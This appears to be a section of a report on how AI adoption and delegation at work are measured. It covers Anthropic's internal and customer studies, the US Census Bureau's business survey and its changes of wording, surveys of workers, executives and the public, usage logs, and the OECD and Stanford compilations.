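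Reduced hiring is harder to see from inside a firm, because researchers interview current employees. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Other changes in a fast-growing company may explain some of that drop, but in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Since managers now look for judgment in the people who direct agents, a firm could keep good supervisors for several years while training too few to replace them.

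### How far the results carry

Anthropic's staff get new models early, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so the six-to-one ratio is not an estimate for an ordinary employer. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy, but a retailer may never organise its work in the same way. Anthropic also sells the agents it is studying. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report ahead of an expected stock market listing. The productivity figures deserve the most suspicion on these grounds because they make the product look good, whereas the finding that staff cannot keep up with their agents is less flattering.

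The customer study covers a wider range of employers, but it samples only companies that use Claude, so it leaves out those that rejected it or gave it up. Sixty-six interviews can reveal ways of reorganising work that a survey designer would not have thought to ask about, though they cannot establish how common each one is.

The imbalance between output and review is the result most likely to hold at other firms, because He and colleagues found it independently at another company. That company also gave staff generous access to AI tools and pushed unusually hard for their use, so the imbalance may be smaller or slower to appear elsewhere. Both cases mainly concern software, where a firm can replace some human review with tests. At the retailer, the customer is often the person best placed to spot a wrongly refused refund, so a study there would also need records of complaints and appeals.

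## Official surveys of AI use by businesses

A study inside one company can follow the work closely but can't show how many other companies work the same way. Statistical offices can survey businesses of every size and industry, but their questions must be short enough for a busy owner to answer. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey runs every two weeks and has covered AI since September 2023.

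### From a list of firms to a percentage

The US Census Bureau draws the sample for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from a list of businesses called a sampling frame. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), this list comes from the bureau's register of businesses and covers non-farm employers with receipts of at least $1,000. It excludes businesses with no employees and public administration, so the results don't cover AI in government departments.

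Each year the bureau groups the businesses in the frame by state and sector and selects about 1.2 million of them, taking the same percentage from almost every group. It divides them into six panels and contacts a different panel, about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks. If the furniture retailer is in the sample, it receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year.

Answering is voluntary, and most businesses don't answer. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, put the response rate at about 10% between November 2025 and February 2026. The bureau compensates with weights. Suppose that each business in the sample stands for five in the country and that one in ten replies. Each reply then has to stand for 50. The bureau adjusts the weights first by state and size of business, then by sector and size, so that a poor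 response from small builders, for example, doesn't leave them underrepresented. The published rate is:

AI use rate = total weight of businesses that answer yes ÷ total weight of all businesses that answer the question

"Do not know" counts as an answer, so a firm that chooses it lowers the rate as much as a firm that says no.

The bureau also publishes a standard error, which shows how much a result could vary by chance from one sample to another. In its example, an estimate of 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point has a 90% confidence interval from 49.2% to 50.8%. This interval doesn't account for bias, such as when AI users are more likely to reply. Suppose 20% of businesses use AI, and 12% of them reply, compared with 9.5% of other businesses. The overall response rate is 10%, but AI users send 24% of the replies. The weights would correct this only to the extent that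 the two groups differed in state, sector or size.

Results also fluctuate from one survey to the next. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists a national rate of 18.9% for the two weeks to 25 January 2026 and 17.5% for the next two weeks. Different businesses answered each time, so an average of six surveys, which includes each panel once, shows the trend better.

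### Two changes of wording

The bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the original wording as deliberately conservative, intended to capture significant uses. But many firms use AI for marketing or accounts, which the first question could easily miss. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second without changing how it used AI.

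The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

| Period of collection | What the bureau asked about | First rate | Last or latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI in "producing goods or services" | 3.7% | About 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI in "any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
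| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November |

A chart that joined the first two rows would show AI use rising by about seven points in two months. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compared the two surveys and attributed the higher figure to the less restrictive question. Under the new wording, the rate took about eleven months to rise by another seven points. Some of the first jump may be real growth, but nobody can say how much, and a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the data when the wording changed.

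An analyst can't repair the series by scaling up the older figures by a single factor either. Allen found that, at the break, the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so each sector would need its own correction. A statistical office can avoid the problem by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of the wording.

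The break also changes how to interpret a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which appeared to show AI use falling to about 12% among businesses with 250 or more employees. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader wording, about 30% of these firms used AI by February 2026 and about 40% by October. The earlier dip therefore concerned a narrow kind of use and was a poor guide to large firms' overall use of AI.

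It is too early to judge the effect of the third wording. The rate of reported AI use hardly changed when the bureau introduced it, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", up from the 10–11% that Allen found in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. The bureau also changed its examples, replacing technical terms such as "machine learning" with uses such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. Clearer examples could lead more firms to say yes while the unfamiliar name leads others to say they don't know, so the wording may have affected answers even though the overall rate held steady.

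### Large firms and employment weighting

The largest firms are the most likely to use AI, but use doesn't always rise with firm size. Willison's averages of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 show slightly higher use among the smallest employers than among those with five to 19 employees.

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
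| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Differences between sectors are wider. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports a national rate of 19.8% in spring 2026, with rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Allen's average for hotels and restaurants was 8% at the end of 2025. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for sectors at about one to three percentage points, so a two-point rise in retail from one survey to the next could be sampling error.

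All these rates count each firm once. An employment-weighted rate instead counts the workers at firms that use AI:

employment-weighted rate = workers at firms that use AI ÷ workers at all firms

Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 100 workers and does. The unweighted rate is 10%, because one firm in ten uses AI. The employment-weighted rate is 53%, because that firm employs 100 of the 190 workers. The weighted rate counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. If only five people in the large firm's marketing team use it, under 3% of all workers do.

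*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. Both figures measure use by firms. The share of workers who use AI was about 55%, according to a household survey in the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

The choice of weights can make a large difference to measured trends in AI use. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. If AI use in this group rises by ten points, roughly as it did between February and October 2026, the ordinary rate, which counts each firm equally, rises by less than a tenth of a point. The employment-weighted rate rises by about 5.6 points, assuming that adoption is spread evenly within the group. Someone who follows only the ordinary rate could therefore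 miss a change at firms that employ millions of people.

Employment weighting has a different weakness for studying whether people lose their place in the economy, because the rate can fall when AI replaces workers. If the firm of 100 uses AI to replace half its staff, it will have 50 of the 140 remaining workers, and the employment-weighted rate will fall from 53% to 36% even though the firm depends more on AI. The ordinary rate will stay at 10%. A researcher would need the number of employees as well as both rates to see what had happened.

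### What the AI supplement found

The US Census Bureau's regular survey takes about nine minutes to complete, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), so it has little room for questions about AI. The bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions, first from December 2023 to February 2024 and then from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded during the second round. That round's questionnaire, the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), lists 15 business functions, from production and customer service to legal compliance, and most of its questions cover the previous six months.

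Bonney and colleagues and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, report the results. The percentages have different bases, which makes them easy to misread.

| Result, winter 2025–26 | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Employees used AI in work tasks | 23% (41% employment-weighted) | All firms |
| AI used in three or fewer functions | 57% | Firms that use AI |
| AI used in sales and marketing | 52% | Firms that use AI |
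| AI used in strategy and business development | 45% | Firms that use AI |
| AI used in information technology | 41% | Firms that use AI |
| AI did a task that an employee used to do | 10% | Firms that use AI |
| AI took over "a large number" of such tasks | 7.1% | Firms where AI took over employees' tasks |

Employees used AI for tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Part of the gap may arise because the regular question covers two weeks and the question about employees covers six months. But Bonney and colleagues also found that employees sometimes use AI without any formal adoption by the firm, and that some firms adopt AI without employees using it for their tasks. Those firms could be using software that works in the background, such as a program that screens payments for fraud.

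Employees mostly use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, for office work. Among firms whose employees use it, 85% reported writing or editing, 50% searching for information or technical help, and 47% analysing documents. Only 13% reported coding. Coding is far more prominent in Anthropic's logs, which count conversations, whereas the survey counts each firm once, however much coding its employees do.

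Strategy's place near the top of the list of functions is striking because Kulveit and colleagues wanted to know how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The survey doesn't measure this, since a manager who asks a chatbot for names for a new range of sofas and a board that follows an AI system's advice on closing a factory could both report using AI for strategy.

#### Tasks and staff

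Tabarrok reports that 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had done before. Bonney and colleagues report 91% for supplementing or enhancing work, and 66% of users relying on AI solely to augment tasks. The 44% and the 91% are consistent if the 91% covers only firms that reported at least one of the three effects. Those firms would be about 48% of AI users (44 ÷ 0.91), and about 21% of them would have used AI for a task an employee used to do.

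*The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), a presentation by a Census Bureau official, reports that about one firm in four uses AI to replace workers' tasks. This can hardly be a share of all firms, since only 18% used AI in any function. The same difference in bases may explain the figure.

"Augment" also means something different here than in Anthropic's reports. In the survey, someone at the firm judges whether AI supplements or enhances an employee's task. Anthropic's classifier categorizes each conversation by how it went. If an employee at the furniture retailer has Claude write a whole sales report from a single prompt and then presents it to the manager, Anthropic would probably classify the conversation as automated, but the retailer could truthfully say that AI had enhanced the employee's work.

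Among firms that have used AI to replace tasks, the extent of replacement seems to have grown. Between the two supplements, the share of these firms in which AI took over a moderate number of tasks rose from 13% to 22%, and the share in which it took over a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. The second supplement came with a broader question about AI use, so the two groups of firms may not be strictly comparable. Both groups are also small. If 18% of firms use AI, 10% of those have replaced tasks, and 7.1% of those have replaced a large number, then firms in the last category make up about 0.13% of all firms, or only about 150 businesses in a survey with 117,000 responses.

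Few firms that use AI say it has affected the size of their workforce. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% saw an increase due to AI, 2.0% saw a decrease and 95.7% saw no change. These figures cover only AI users because firms that report no AI use skip the question. The percentages are very close to those from two years earlier, and Tabarrok found essentially the same result when he weighted firms by employment.

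This is good evidence against widespread cuts that managers attribute to AI, but weaker evidence about hiring, because the question concerns total employment. If the retailer used its assistant instead of hiring three people for the Christmas rush, its total employment didn't change. The interviews at Anthropic's customers suggest that such cases matter. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a plan to add a question about AI's effect on new employees to the regular survey, along with existing questions on total employment and generative AI. The new question would partly fill the gap in evidence about hiring.

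Bonney and colleagues also found that, among firms using AI, those that used it in more functions or invested more in changing their operations around it were more likely to report a decrease in staff. Employees' use of AI for tasks had no significant link to staff cuts after accounting for those two factors. This fits the idea that firms lose fewer jobs to AI tools that employees adopt themselves than to AI that management builds into the business. But a firm that already wanted to reduce costs might both invest in AI and cut staff, and Jarmin warns that it is difficult to establish from surveys like this one what AI caused.

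### Expected and actual use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with the rates businesses reported six months later. Adoption at first grew more slowly than expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. The BEA's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports an average error of no more than two percentage points, with large differences between industries.

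An error of two percentage points was large when only about 4% of firms used AI. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. By contrast, in late 2025 over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. AI use in finance and professional services still grew faster than firms in those sectors had forecast.

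Close agreement in the totals doesn't show that individual firms can predict what they will do. If 5% of firms expect to start using AI and don't, while another 5% start without expecting to, the national forecast is exactly right even though 10% of firms were wrong. Since each business stays in the sample for a year, the Census Bureau could check the accuracy of individual forecasts by comparing a firm's forecast with its answer 24 weeks later, at least for firms that respond both times.

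Highfill and Samuels also examined whether early adopters achieved their aims, using the reasons firms gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018. In industries where firms more often cited automating labour as a reason, labour's contribution to output growth did not show a statistically significant fall relative to other industries. The data were coarse and the AI was much weaker than today's, so this finding is a poor guide to what agents will do. But it does show that a firm's stated intention to replace labour is poor evidence that labour's role has shrunk.

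### Surveys in other countries

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes yearly figures from surveys of enterprises with at least ten employees or self-employed people. The surveys list several technologies, such as speech recognition, machine learning and text generation, and an enterprise counts as an AI user if it uses any of them. The share of enterprises using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025. One item on the list covers both technologies that automate workflows and technologies that assist in decision-making, so a firm whose software rejects refund claims by itself and a firm whose software advises an employee could both tick it.

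Statistics Canada asks about AI in its quarterly Canadian Survey on Business Conditions. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 6.1% a year earlier. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, and in late September 2025 about 23% of businesses reported using some form of it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority reported that 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024. These headline rates don't distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that takes actions, or show whether a person reviews the result.

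The figures also don't show which country is ahead, even apart from their different dates. Canada's wording resembles the wording that the US Census Bureau dropped, so its 12.2% is more comparable to the American figure of 10% for September 2025 than to the 17.3% for November. Canada's survey also covers 12 months, compared with two weeks in the US, so it counts more firms that tried AI and then stopped. According to Allen, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, which would make them too small for Eurostat's surveys. The OECD tries to harmonise such figures, but it can't add details that the national offices never collected.

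### What "uses AI" can hide

Suppose the furniture retailer has one chatbot that tells customers when the shop is open, while a competitor lets AI agents set prices, order stock, choose suppliers and settle complaints. The American questionnaire would record the two businesses as follows.

| Question | Retailer with one chatbot | Retailer run largely by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | Yes | Yes |
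| Which functions? | Customer service | Most of the 15 |
| Did AI do tasks that employees used to do? | Perhaps a small number | A large number |
| Who reviews, overrules or stops the AI? | No question | No question |

The regular survey contains only the first of these questions. Unlike the headline figure, the supplement tells the two firms apart, but it measures how widely a firm uses AI more than how much authority it hands over. A third retailer might use a chatbot to draft text in 12 functions, with employees checking every draft. It would look more dependent on AI than a retailer whose only AI agent refuses refunds with no way for customers to appeal.

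The questionnaire touches on delegation but doesn't measure it. Its definition of AI includes systems that make decisions, and its examples include "virtual agents". But a yes doesn't show which example the respondent had in mind, and the supplement has no question about what an agent may do without approval. Even if it did, respondents might not know the answer, especially in large firms where several departments have bought their own systems.

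Answers about reorganisation at least suggest that the second kind of retailer is rare. Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, and that 15% had developed new workflows. A firm could hardly hand most of its operations to agents without new workflows, so firms that had done so were probably well under 15% of AI users last winter, or less than 3% of all employers. Agents have spread quickly since then, so the next supplement's results may differ.

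The supplement can also pick up some moves away from AI, because firms that don't plan to use it can give the reason that previous or current use "did not meet expectations". Jedlička expects this kind of reversal, but a simple adoption rate hides it because new adopters can outnumber the firms that give up. That answer doesn't cover a firm that keeps its AI systems but takes a decision back from them, as the retailer would if it returned refund appeals to its employees.

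The survey covers only businesses with employees, which excludes the most extreme case of delegation. If an owner dismissed the last employee and ran the shop with agents alone, the business would drop out of the frame the next time the bureau drew one. It would then be included in neither the ordinary rate nor the employment-weighted one.

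## Surveys of workers, executives and the public

In a business survey, one person answers for a whole company, whereas people in surveys of individuals report their own use of AI. Surveys of individuals also cover groups that business surveys leave out, such as civil servants and people who use AI only at home. Allen compared the Census Bureau's business survey with a survey of workers and a survey of executives, and the results for late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%.

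| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | One person per business | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18–64 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers at firms that use large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers at firms that use any kind of AI | 78% |

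The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and 1,032 executives answered its AI questions in November 2025.

### Why the figures differ

Suppose the furniture retailer has 300 employees and 60 of them use AI at work. It can correctly count as one firm in the Census Bureau's figure, as 60 workers in the second row of the table, and as 300 workers in the executives' figures.

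Allen thinks differences in units and samples are the biggest reason for the gap. But weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's rate only from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. The remaining 46 points are the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, the share of workers at firms that use AI.

Differences in the questions explain part of the remaining gap. The executives went through a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a furniture maker with a robotic arm could report using AI without using a chatbot. Counting only large language models lowers the figure from 78% to 54%, still 22 points above the Census Bureau's weighted rate for all types of AI. Allen suggests that businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use,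 despite its broader wording.

The period a question covers also affects the results. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, while the worker survey's question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", specifies no period. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers said yes, 35.2% had used it for work in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily.

Employers may also be unaware of some of their employees' AI use. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, firms employing 41% of all workers said that employees had used AI for their tasks in the previous six months. In the worker survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI. Both results could be accurate only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and hardly anyone did elsewhere, which is implausible. The worker survey covers some people whom the business survey excludes, and it may overstate use, but the most likely explanation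 is that many businesses don't know about some of their employees' use.

Allen doubts that unapproved use is still a major cause of the differences, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. This argument is good for the executives' survey but weaker for the Census survey, in which 10–11% of respondents didn't know whether their business used AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI, because investors and boards expect AI to make firms more efficient.

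### How often and how long people use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming created the worker survey's questions on generative AI. About 5,000 people have answered them each quarter since August 2024. Respondents come from an online panel that is not a random sample of the population, so the economists set targets for age, education, income and other traits and weight the answers. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they explain that they also drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time.

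A panel like this could attract people who are unusually comfortable with technology, so the researchers compared its results with government surveys on matters they had not used to select the sample, such as earnings and working from home. The results agreed closely. Their figures for ChatGPT use also matched those from a survey that recruited people by postal address.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job, 55% of adults under 65 used it outside work, and 62% used it for one or the other. They treat these figures as lower bounds because people may not notice AI built into other software.

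The survey also asks people who used AI for work in the previous week on how many days they did so, and how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% when the series began in late 2024. It concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. The figures give little support for this, because the number of users also grew:

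share of work hours assisted = share of workers who used AI × average share of their hours assisted

About 26% of workers had used AI in the previous week in late 2024, and 39% in the second quarter of 2026. AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours in the first period and 6.3% in the second. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assisted 15.6% of a user's hours in the first period (4.1 ÷ 26.3) and 16.1% in the second (6.3 ÷ 39.2). Nearly all the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore came from new users. Bick and colleagues likewise found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work stayed flat.

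Delegation could have grown anyway. The retailer's programmer might once have spent an hour going through code with a chatbot, and might now spend an hour starting and checking three agents. The hours would be the same, but the programmer would have handed over far more of the work.

The survey also measures use by task. Software identifies each respondent's occupation and displays its ten most important tasks from O\*NET. Respondents mark the tasks they do, and AI users then mark those that AI regularly helps with. Over 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but no task has a rate above 70%, so a substantial share of the people who do each task do it without regular help from AI. This matters for human influence because these people preserve the skill, and employers can compare AI's work with theirs.

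Chief executives have one of the highest adoption rates, at about 80%, compared with 8% for receptionists. People who make important decisions are therefore using AI, but the adoption rate doesn't distinguish between an executive who has a chatbot tidy up a speech and one who follows its advice on closing a warehouse.

Other polls show how much the threshold for "use" matters. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated summary of the firm's polling, reports that as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, up from 8% in mid-2025. The summary also reports that 49% of employees say their organisation has introduced AI, but then restates this as 49% of organisations. The share of employees and the share of organisations are different quantities, for the same reason that the Census Bureau's 18%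 and 32% are.

### What people hand over

Most surveys ask whether and how often people use AI, but a few come closer to measuring delegation. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 workers in July about ten common tasks. For 20% of them, AI now did most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

This question is useful because it identifies whom AI replaced. When the retailer's manager gives sales figures to AI instead of an analyst, the manager is delegating as before, but the analyst has lost a part in the work and the chance to point out that the figures do not support the manager's plan. A survey of managers alone would probably record only that the analysis now takes less time.

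Epoch AI also asked how much workers edit what AI produces. In 66% of cases they used it unchanged or with minor edits, and in 5% they reworked most of it or started again. Only 6% used it with no changes, so most people seem to look at the result. But each worker gave one answer per task, however many outputs the task involved, so the 66% is not a share of all AI output. A minor edit also doesn't show how carefully the worker checked the output. They may have checked every figure and found one mistake, or changed the greeting and sent the rest unread.

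Workers report fairly modest changes. In the Gallup article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are handing over their thinking to AI, because they could put the same effort into other work and stop practising the judgment that AI now supplies.

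Surveys of the public cover decisions outside work. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Of these adults, 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. A fifth of adults used them for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support. The survey did not establish whether people followed the medical advice or took it to a doctor.

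More people read AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they read them. People choose to open a chatbot, but search companies decide whether to show a summary. People may therefore underestimate how much AI shapes what they read, even if they answer honestly.

### The Anthropic Economic Index Survey

Anthropic can compare what its own customers say about AI with what they do with it, which is not possible in most surveys. It began surveying Claude users in April 2026 and linked their answers to usage records from mid-May to early June. For each person, it randomly sampled up to 20 sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

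The respondents are very unlike the general population. About 30% work in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, so raising the proportion of women from 12% to 50% would lower the sample's average automation share by about three points (0.38 × 7.3). The survey also reached only regular users of Claude, which is a bigger problem because people who tried it and felt that it took over their work may have stopped using it.

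Anthropic asked respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, both today and in the coming year, with five answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". Nearly six in ten gave a higher answer for the coming year than for today, and over a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Many said that AI lacked the judgment and knowledge of context that their jobs required.

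These answers describe what people believe AI could do, and a worker might keep doing a task that AI could take over. The answers were generally higher than observed exposure, Anthropic's estimate of the tasks people already do with Claude. People with a larger share of automated sessions also gave higher answers. They may have learned what Claude can do by handing over whole tasks, or they may hand over more because they already trusted it.

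#### Optimism among heavy delegators

Anthropic asked people how AI would affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. For each aspect, people who delegated more to AI, as measured by their automated sessions, were more likely to expect a benefit. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job.

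People who are already enthusiastic about AI may simply delegate more to it. Anthropic found much the same pattern after controlling for how long people had used Claude, but this does little to rule out that explanation, because early adopters are not necessarily enthusiasts. The result is evidence against the idea that heavy users feel pushed aside. It is much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because 80,000 Hours describes that process as beginning with people who adopt AI successfully and like the results.

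People can also be optimistic about their own jobs while worrying about other people's. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%. If they are right, surveys of employed people will show more optimism as the workers most at risk lose their jobs and drop out of the sample.

#### Learning and loss of skill

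Overall, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, and about equally likely to say they learned more. Their answers are contrary to the common fear that people who hand over whole tasks stop learning.

Anthropic warns that the answers do not rule out a loss of skill, since skills can erode even while they become more valuable and people feel they are learning. An employee at the retailer might learn a lot about consumer law from Claude and still become worse at spotting an unfair settlement, and the survey would detect only the learning.

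The sampling also makes a flat result harder to interpret. If someone automates half of their sessions, a sample of five will usually contain between one and four automated ones. Errors of this size make it harder to distinguish heavy delegators from light ones, which can hide a real relationship. Anthropic did find a relationship with the value of skills in the same data, so the errors cannot have hidden every relationship. Testing people on a task without AI, and again a year later, would provide much better evidence about skill.

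### Reported and logged use

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with chat histories that users had downloaded and donated. The two agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT, though survey answers implied about 2.5 more sessions a week than the chat histories did. Minutes per session were similar.

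The survey and the logs differed on what people did. The share of respondents who described their typical prompt as a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher than the share of logged prompts of that length. One-line requests were much more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. People seem to remember the substantial request and forget the quick ones, such as "make it shorter". Quick requests are also some of the best evidence that a person is steering the result, so a survey could miss supervision as well as use.

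The thesis is only a first test, because it compared two groups of 24 people without matching anyone's answers to their own history. Differences between the groups may therefore explain some of what it found. Researchers could settle this by using the design of Anthropic's survey to ask people how they had used Claude in the past week and compare each answer with that person's sessions.

Browsing records can make AI use look much rarer than surveys do without contradicting them. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million website visits, in which AI made up less than 1% of most people's browsing. Someone whose browsing is 0.5% AI would still truthfully tell Gallup or Pew that they use it. Browsing records also miss AI use in phone apps and office software.

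Surveys and chat logs also give different results about tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their survey's task results with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and found correlations below 0.4 between every pair of sources, including between different companies' logs. They think much of the disagreement arises because classifiers usually don't know the user's occupation. Classifiers assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing written material, but O\*NET lists this task for occupations held by only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract with ChatGPT would probably describe the work as drafting legal documents. Workers' own answers are probably a better guide than chat logs to which workers are handing over which parts of their jobs.

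*Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) warns that students who use AI heavily have the most trouble recalling how many prompts they sent for an assignment. The students also said whether the AI had served as an assistant, a peer or an expert, but the researchers could not verify whether their answers reflected differences in use or different understandings of the words. Any survey that asks whether AI "helps" or "decides" has the same problem.

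People may also have reasons to hide their use. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could punish others by destroying their money. They punished people who had used a language model. They also punished people who said they hadn't used one more than people whose records showed they hadn't, presumably because they suspected some of lying. An anonymous survey removes much of the risk of admitting use, but employees may not trust a survey that comes from their employer. If their firm rewards AI use, they also have a reason to exaggerate it.

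### Reported control

People can misjudge how much control they have, even when they are honest and remember events well. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts mostly chose whichever option their agent had been randomly assigned to favour, yet they could truthfully have told a pollster that they had made the decision themselves. An ordinary survey has no random assignment to reveal this influence.

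Feelings of control still matter because someone who feels powerless may not try to challenge a decision. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that most Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives. The Claude users who expect AI to give them more autonomy at work may feel differently because they chose an AI product and give it instructions. Pew's respondents also include people who deal with AI because a company or public office has adopted it. For example, the retailer's agent could refuse a refund to a customer who has never used a chatbot and so counts as a non-user in every adoption figure.

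## The OECD observatory and the Stanford AI Index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, runs an online AI observatory and several databases. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report. Both mostly compile data that other organisations collected, including some of the surveys and usage logs in earlier sections.

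The OECD observatory and the Stanford AI Index are compilations, so they can be used to monitor a change only if somebody has measured it. They also carry over the weaknesses of their sources and often omit the original caveats. Two compilations may agree only because they used the same survey.

### The OECD.AI observatory

The observatory's policy database, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National officials and OECD analysts submit the entries, so the database grows when they report something. Its entry about itself, for example, dates from July 2025, and an analyst updated it that December. In *Introducing GAIIN*, a post about the database, the OECD promises officials a simpler way to submit entries.

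The United Nations has 193 member states, so most countries must be missing from the database. It also has gaps for the countries it does cover. Oxera took most of the policies in its *AI Policy Map* (2026) from the database but had to add others by hand. Each entry records only what a government has announced. The database could include a law that requires a person to review benefit decisions, but it would not show how often reviewers overturn those decisions.

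The observatory's live charts use outside data from LinkedIn on jobs and skills, Preqin on investment, GitHub on software, and OpenRouter on model usage. These charts can be more current than a yearly survey, but each covers only the people who use the service that supplies its data. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to many companies' models. If developers left it and bought access directly from those companies, the chart would show a fall in usage even if they delegated as much as before.

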